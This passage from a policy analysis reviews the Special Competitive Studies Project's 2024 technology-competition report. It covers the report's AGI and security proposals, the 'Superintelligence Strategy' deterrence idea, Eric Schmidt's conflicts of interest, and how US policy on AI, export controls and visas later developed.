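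The memo is more precise about ownership than the 2024 report but no better on cost. SCSP calls several AGI moonshots affordable because AGI is "not a pure hardware game", which is hard to reconcile with its 2024 view that very few countries or companies could afford frontier systems.

The memo's safety recommendations mainly concern security. SCSP wants stronger protection against theft and sabotage, and export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. It calls for international cooperation on security research but again proposes no alignment programme. Yet it describes one of China's national AGI institutes, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, as "dedicated to building safe and controllable AGI systems".

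Two months later, Schmidt warned against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued that such a project assumes rivals would accept American dominance, but that China would be more likely to see it as a threat to its survival and try to sabotage it, first through cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by striking data centres. A project that large would also be very hard to hide.

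"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that the threat of sabotage will discourage any country from trying to dominate through AI. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But each side needs to know how close the other is to a dangerous breakthrough, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

The paper and SCSP's memo take different positions on a Manhattan Project, but both apply methods from nuclear non-proliferation to AI and consider attacks on an enemy's systems. SCSP asks the National Security Council for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others have turned against the United States. Schmidt and his co-authors assume that China could do the same to American systems. SCSP should have given that possibility heavy weight when it argued for a crash programme.

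In August 2025, Schmidt went further in a *New York Times* essay with Selina Xu, a technology researcher who worked for him. They argued that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI, whose arrival was uncertain, while China was applying existing AI across its economy, and that the United States should pay more attention to adoption. The Federation of American Scientists panel later linked this approach to China's "AI Plus" strategy.

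SCSP's 2024 programme already included proposals for AI adoption, though it gave them less prominence than AGI. For example, SCSP suggests that the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal network that supports small and medium-sized manufacturers, could help these firms install industrial AI and robots, which many have been slow to adopt. SCSP considers the partnership badly underfunded by the standards of other industrialised countries, but does not propose a budget.

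## How Washington received the report, and what became of its proposals

Few of the policymakers SCSP wrote for responded publicly to the report, but SCSP had much better access to Washington than this suggests. Several later policies resemble the report's proposals. Many of those ideas were circulating well before May 2024, however, so the resemblance does not prove that the report influenced the policies.

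### A quiet reception

"Vision for Competitiveness" appears to have received few independent reviews. In June 2024 a local newspaper's website carried NewsUSA's *New Report Outlines a Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), but this was syndicated publicity, part of SCSP's marketing, and isn't evidence of what readers thought.

The fullest outside discussion of the report was the CFR panel, about three weeks after publication. Baird called Bajraktari's work "always really important" and recommended the report's account of American strengths in innovation and alliances, but she did not want the audience to leave afraid of China. In her view, the steps needed to compete were largely ones the country should take for its own sake.

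Audience members were more critical of the report. Munish Walther-Puri called it "visionary in some important ways" but asked how the contest it described between two countries would look from Europe. Bajraktari answered that SCSP saw a contest between democracies and autocracies, with India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on the democratic side.

Esther Dyson, the first chair of ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, thought America's biggest vulnerability was at home. She worried that companies could manipulate the public and were careless about where their money came from. Bajraktari replied that technology companies had learned from the experience of social media and that their leaders were now asking Congress to regulate AI. SCSP's proposals on disinformation target foreign governments, so they would do little to address Dyson's concerns.

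Lauren Wagner, an investor, asked about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that critics expected to hurt open-source development. Bajraktari, who had not read the bill, said that shutting down open source entirely was "probably a bridge too far" and that someone had to find a way to reduce the risk. The report doesn't go further than that either.

SCSP gave reporters more detail when it wrote about narrower subjects. Federal News Network's *Tech panel pushes ‘new public-private model’ for competition with China* describes SCSP's advice to strengthen existing regulators instead of creating new ones. Coverage of a later defence report, available from George Washington University, describes plans for a Digital Command to take over Cyber Command's role, and a Digital Warfare Corps to staff it. The 2024 report mentions an information warfare service only in part of one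 sentence.

The report's timing may matter more than its reviews. SCSP asked Washington to accelerate AGI a few weeks before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. "Situational Awareness" argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the US government would end up running a national project to build it, and it drew wide attention to the idea of an AGI race with China. SCSP's earlier request suggests that mainstream national security circles were moving in this direction without Aschenbrenner's influence.

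His essays probably still did more to spread the idea. They gave dates and estimates of computing power that readers could argue with, while many of SCSP's proposals are so general that quite different policies would satisfy them.

### Friends in government

SCSP was well known in Washington long before 2024. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave a keynote at its summit in September 2022. He said the United States should no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in some foundational technologies, including advanced chips, and needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan's choice to explain the policy at SCSP's summit is good evidence of the group's standing, but it does not show that SCSP shaped the policy.

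Six senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, spoke at the following year's summit, Bajraktari recalled in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, his submission to a Senate forum on AI. Schmidt appeared before House committees in March and May 2023. His biography for the March hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023), identifies him by his SCSP role. A report by the Council on Competitiveness (2025) lists Bajraktari as a keynote speaker at a meeting where Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, also spoke.

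Personal ties explain some of this access. Bajraktari had been chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in the first Trump administration. *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of Schmidt, counts at least 24 fellows in influential government posts through a Federation of American Scientists programme that he helped to fund. Those fellows did not work for SCSP, but they were part of the same network.

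SCSP's most public event is the AI+ Expo, a free technology fair in Washington. Goldman (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* that thousands of officials, officers, executives and students attended the second expo, and described "soft lobbying" everywhere. Tesla demonstrated self-driving cars while Elon Musk was pressing lawmakers on the rules for them. OpenAI promoted a model it had just installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, came to meet the people who decide where to build data centres.

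Not everyone there shared Schmidt's outlook. The International Committee of the Red Cross used its stand to ask whether AI makes wars better or worse, and protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide" during his keynote.

### Schmidt's investments

Goldman writes that Schmidt is SCSP's main funder and that the organisation is a subsidiary of his family's private foundation. Schmidt also chairs SCSP, which asks the government to spend more on technologies in which he invests.

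The criticism began with the federal commission. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure of financial conflicts when he joined, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and that the government withheld all of it in response to a public records request. EPIC calls SCSP "a privatized version" of the commission. It also objects to an SCSP blog post that attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling".

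Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that Schmidt's AI investments while he led the commission were "absolutely a conflict of interest", though legal. The Sherbrooke Record, which reprinted the story, adds that nothing indicates Schmidt broke the law or any ethics rule, and that he complied with disclosure requirements. According to Newsio, Shaub thought Schmidt could have told the public about his AI investments, released the whole disclosure or stopped investing in AI during his term.

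SCSP's first major report revived the issue in 2022. Santa Clara University's *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report* records that John Pelissero, a scholar of government ethics, commented on Schmidt's apparently conflicting interests. The Tech Transparency Project later concluded that Schmidt had pursued personal and business connections with China's AI industry while warning American officials about it. SCSP declined to comment on those findings.

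On a disclosure form for his May 2023 testimony (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), Schmidt stated that he had numerous investments and named four companies in which he was a director, officer or adviser, including Rebellion Defense, which makes military software, and SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology. The list was not complete, since he introduced it with "including but not limited to". Shaub himself also accepts a practical defence, that government needs experts and people who know the AI industry well often have money in it.

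Schmidt's conflict of interest does not make SCSP's advice wrong. Some of its proposals, such as more research money for universities, would help him only indirectly, and tighter limits on trade with China could hurt an investor with connections there. The conflict is greater where SCSP wants the government to buy unproven technology or share risk with private investors. At the 2025 Expo, Schmidt said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to makers of defensive drones, and mentioned that many of them were exhibiting there. Independent estimates of cost and benefit would best address suspicions about such proposals, but the 2024 report seldom provides them.

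### Agreement with the Senate, and where it came from

SCSP says in a footnote that its priorities for innovation align with "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", the roadmap that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024. Both documents call for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research and for the National AI Research Resource.

The agreement was not fully independent. The $32 billion figure came from Schmidt's federal AI commission. Bajraktari then asked the same four senators for it in his 2023 statement, along with the research resource, more H-1B visas, guidelines for AI in classrooms and an Office of Global Competition Analysis. The senators credited the figure to the commission in their roadmap, and SCSP cited the roadmap days later. This is the clearest sign of influence by SCSP's leaders, but that influence reached the Senate from the commission,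 and the 2024 report played no part in it.

The senators were more cautious about AGI. They asked congressional committees to define it and assess its likelihood and dangers before settling on a policy. SCSP cites the roadmap as a path to American leadership in AI, but SCSP wanted the country to accelerate AGI while the task force was still studying the risks.

### The record of the main proposals

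The table tracks what happened to eight of SCSP's proposals. "Resemblance" means that a later policy has similar content, but there is no good evidence it came from SCSP.

| SCSP's proposal in 2024 | What happened | Influence or resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| A national AGI task force | Congress ordered a Pentagon committee on future AI in the defence act for 2026 | Resemblance, with a much narrower remit |
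| Federal research at 1% of GDP, and $32 billion for AI | AI research received about a tenth of that sum in 2025, and the president sought cuts to research overall for 2026 | The $32 billion came from the earlier commission; Congress did not fund it |
| An office to compare the US with its rivals | Senators introduced bills in 2022 and 2023, but neither passed | Shared idea; the first bill came before SCSP's 2022 report |
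| A White House lead for economic security | Experts continued to call for better coordination | No evidence of influence |
| Broader export controls | The administration loosened limits on chip sales to China | Policy moved the other way |
| More H-1B visas | President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications in September 2025 | Policy moved the other way |
| AI in all public classrooms | An executive order of April 2025 created a task force on AI education and steered existing grants towards it | Resemblance |
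| A "Tech Export Accelerator" to help sell American technology to allies | The government began a programme in July 2025 to export complete packages of American AI | Resemblance |

Credit for the analysis office, for example, is hard to assign. Senator Michael Bennet, who spoke at SCSP's 2023 summit, and two colleagues proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis in June 2022. SCSP's first report used the same name three months later. Bennet may have talked to SCSP before he wrote the bill, or SCSP may have adopted his idea because it already had support in Congress.

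SCSP wanted the economic-security lead to serve on both the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. Earlier administrations had a deputy national security adviser for international economics who did this, so the proposal's main additions were a written strategy and more authority over tools such as sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Task Force Outlines Economic Security Plan* addresses the same problem but proposes an Economic Security Center in the Commerce Department. That may be more practical, because Commerce already administers export controls and has staff who know the industries concerned.

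### AGI after the election

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. This went well beyond the strategy SCSP had requested in May. SCSP began to call for "Manhattan-styled programs" two months after the Commission did, so it more likely followed the Commission than led it.

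Washington has not built such a programme. The closest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an explicit comparison to the Manhattan Project. It brings together the Energy Department's laboratories, data and computers to speed up scientific research with AI. It has the national ambition of an SCSP moonshot, but AGI is not its goal.

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is the closest thing to the task force SCSP proposed. Congress told the department to set it up by April 2026 and to report by the end of January 2027. The committee's work includes forecasting the development of advanced AI, such as AGI, and studying what adversaries are doing, which covers much of the first job SCSP gave its task force. But it leaves out schools and most of the economy, and its members are defence officials, whereas SCSP wanted industry, universities and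 civil society to take part.

The administration's main statement on AI, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, shares SCSP's view that the United States must win a technology race. Like SCSP's report, the plan has three pillars, which in its case are innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. These similarities are weak evidence of SCSP's influence, since by 2025 both parties wanted more data centres, more electricity and more AI exports to allies.

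The plan encourages open-weight models, on which SCSP had no settled position, and recommends research into understanding and controlling AI systems, which SCSP had left out. It has no equivalent of SCSP's programme for skilled immigration.

A White House plan also cannot supply new money or permanent institutions by itself. The plan had to be explained to Congress, and a Senate subcommittee on science and competitiveness made it the subject of its first hearing of the session, according to a record published by the U.S. Senate. The chairman of a House subcommittee said at a hearing that it was "critical that Congress now step up to the plate", according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press.

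### Chips and visas

Export controls had been the strongest part of the consensus SCSP relied on. Sullivan's 2022 speech, the controls that followed and SCSP's report were all based on the assumption that Washington would keep tightening them. In December 2025, however, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

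Opponents soon took their case to Congress. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "a few myths" had begun to lead policymakers towards a losing path in AI (FDD, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). Three months later Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, compared selling China the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). He asked Congress to maintain export controls and close the loopholes, which is similar to what SCSP had recommended.

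The debate continued in July, when Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, criticised the easing in an interview with Defense One (2026) and called for much more aggressive action against smuggling. SCSP had also asked for stronger enforcement. That advice would be useful under almost any export policy, because someone has to check where the chips go even under a permissive rule.

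Immigration policy has moved further from what SCSP wanted. The $100,000 fee makes it much more expensive to hire specialists from abroad, particularly for start-ups and universities. Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post that lawmakers and experts at a congressional hearing on Chinese technology theft had also warned that American immigration and research policies could be holding back innovation.
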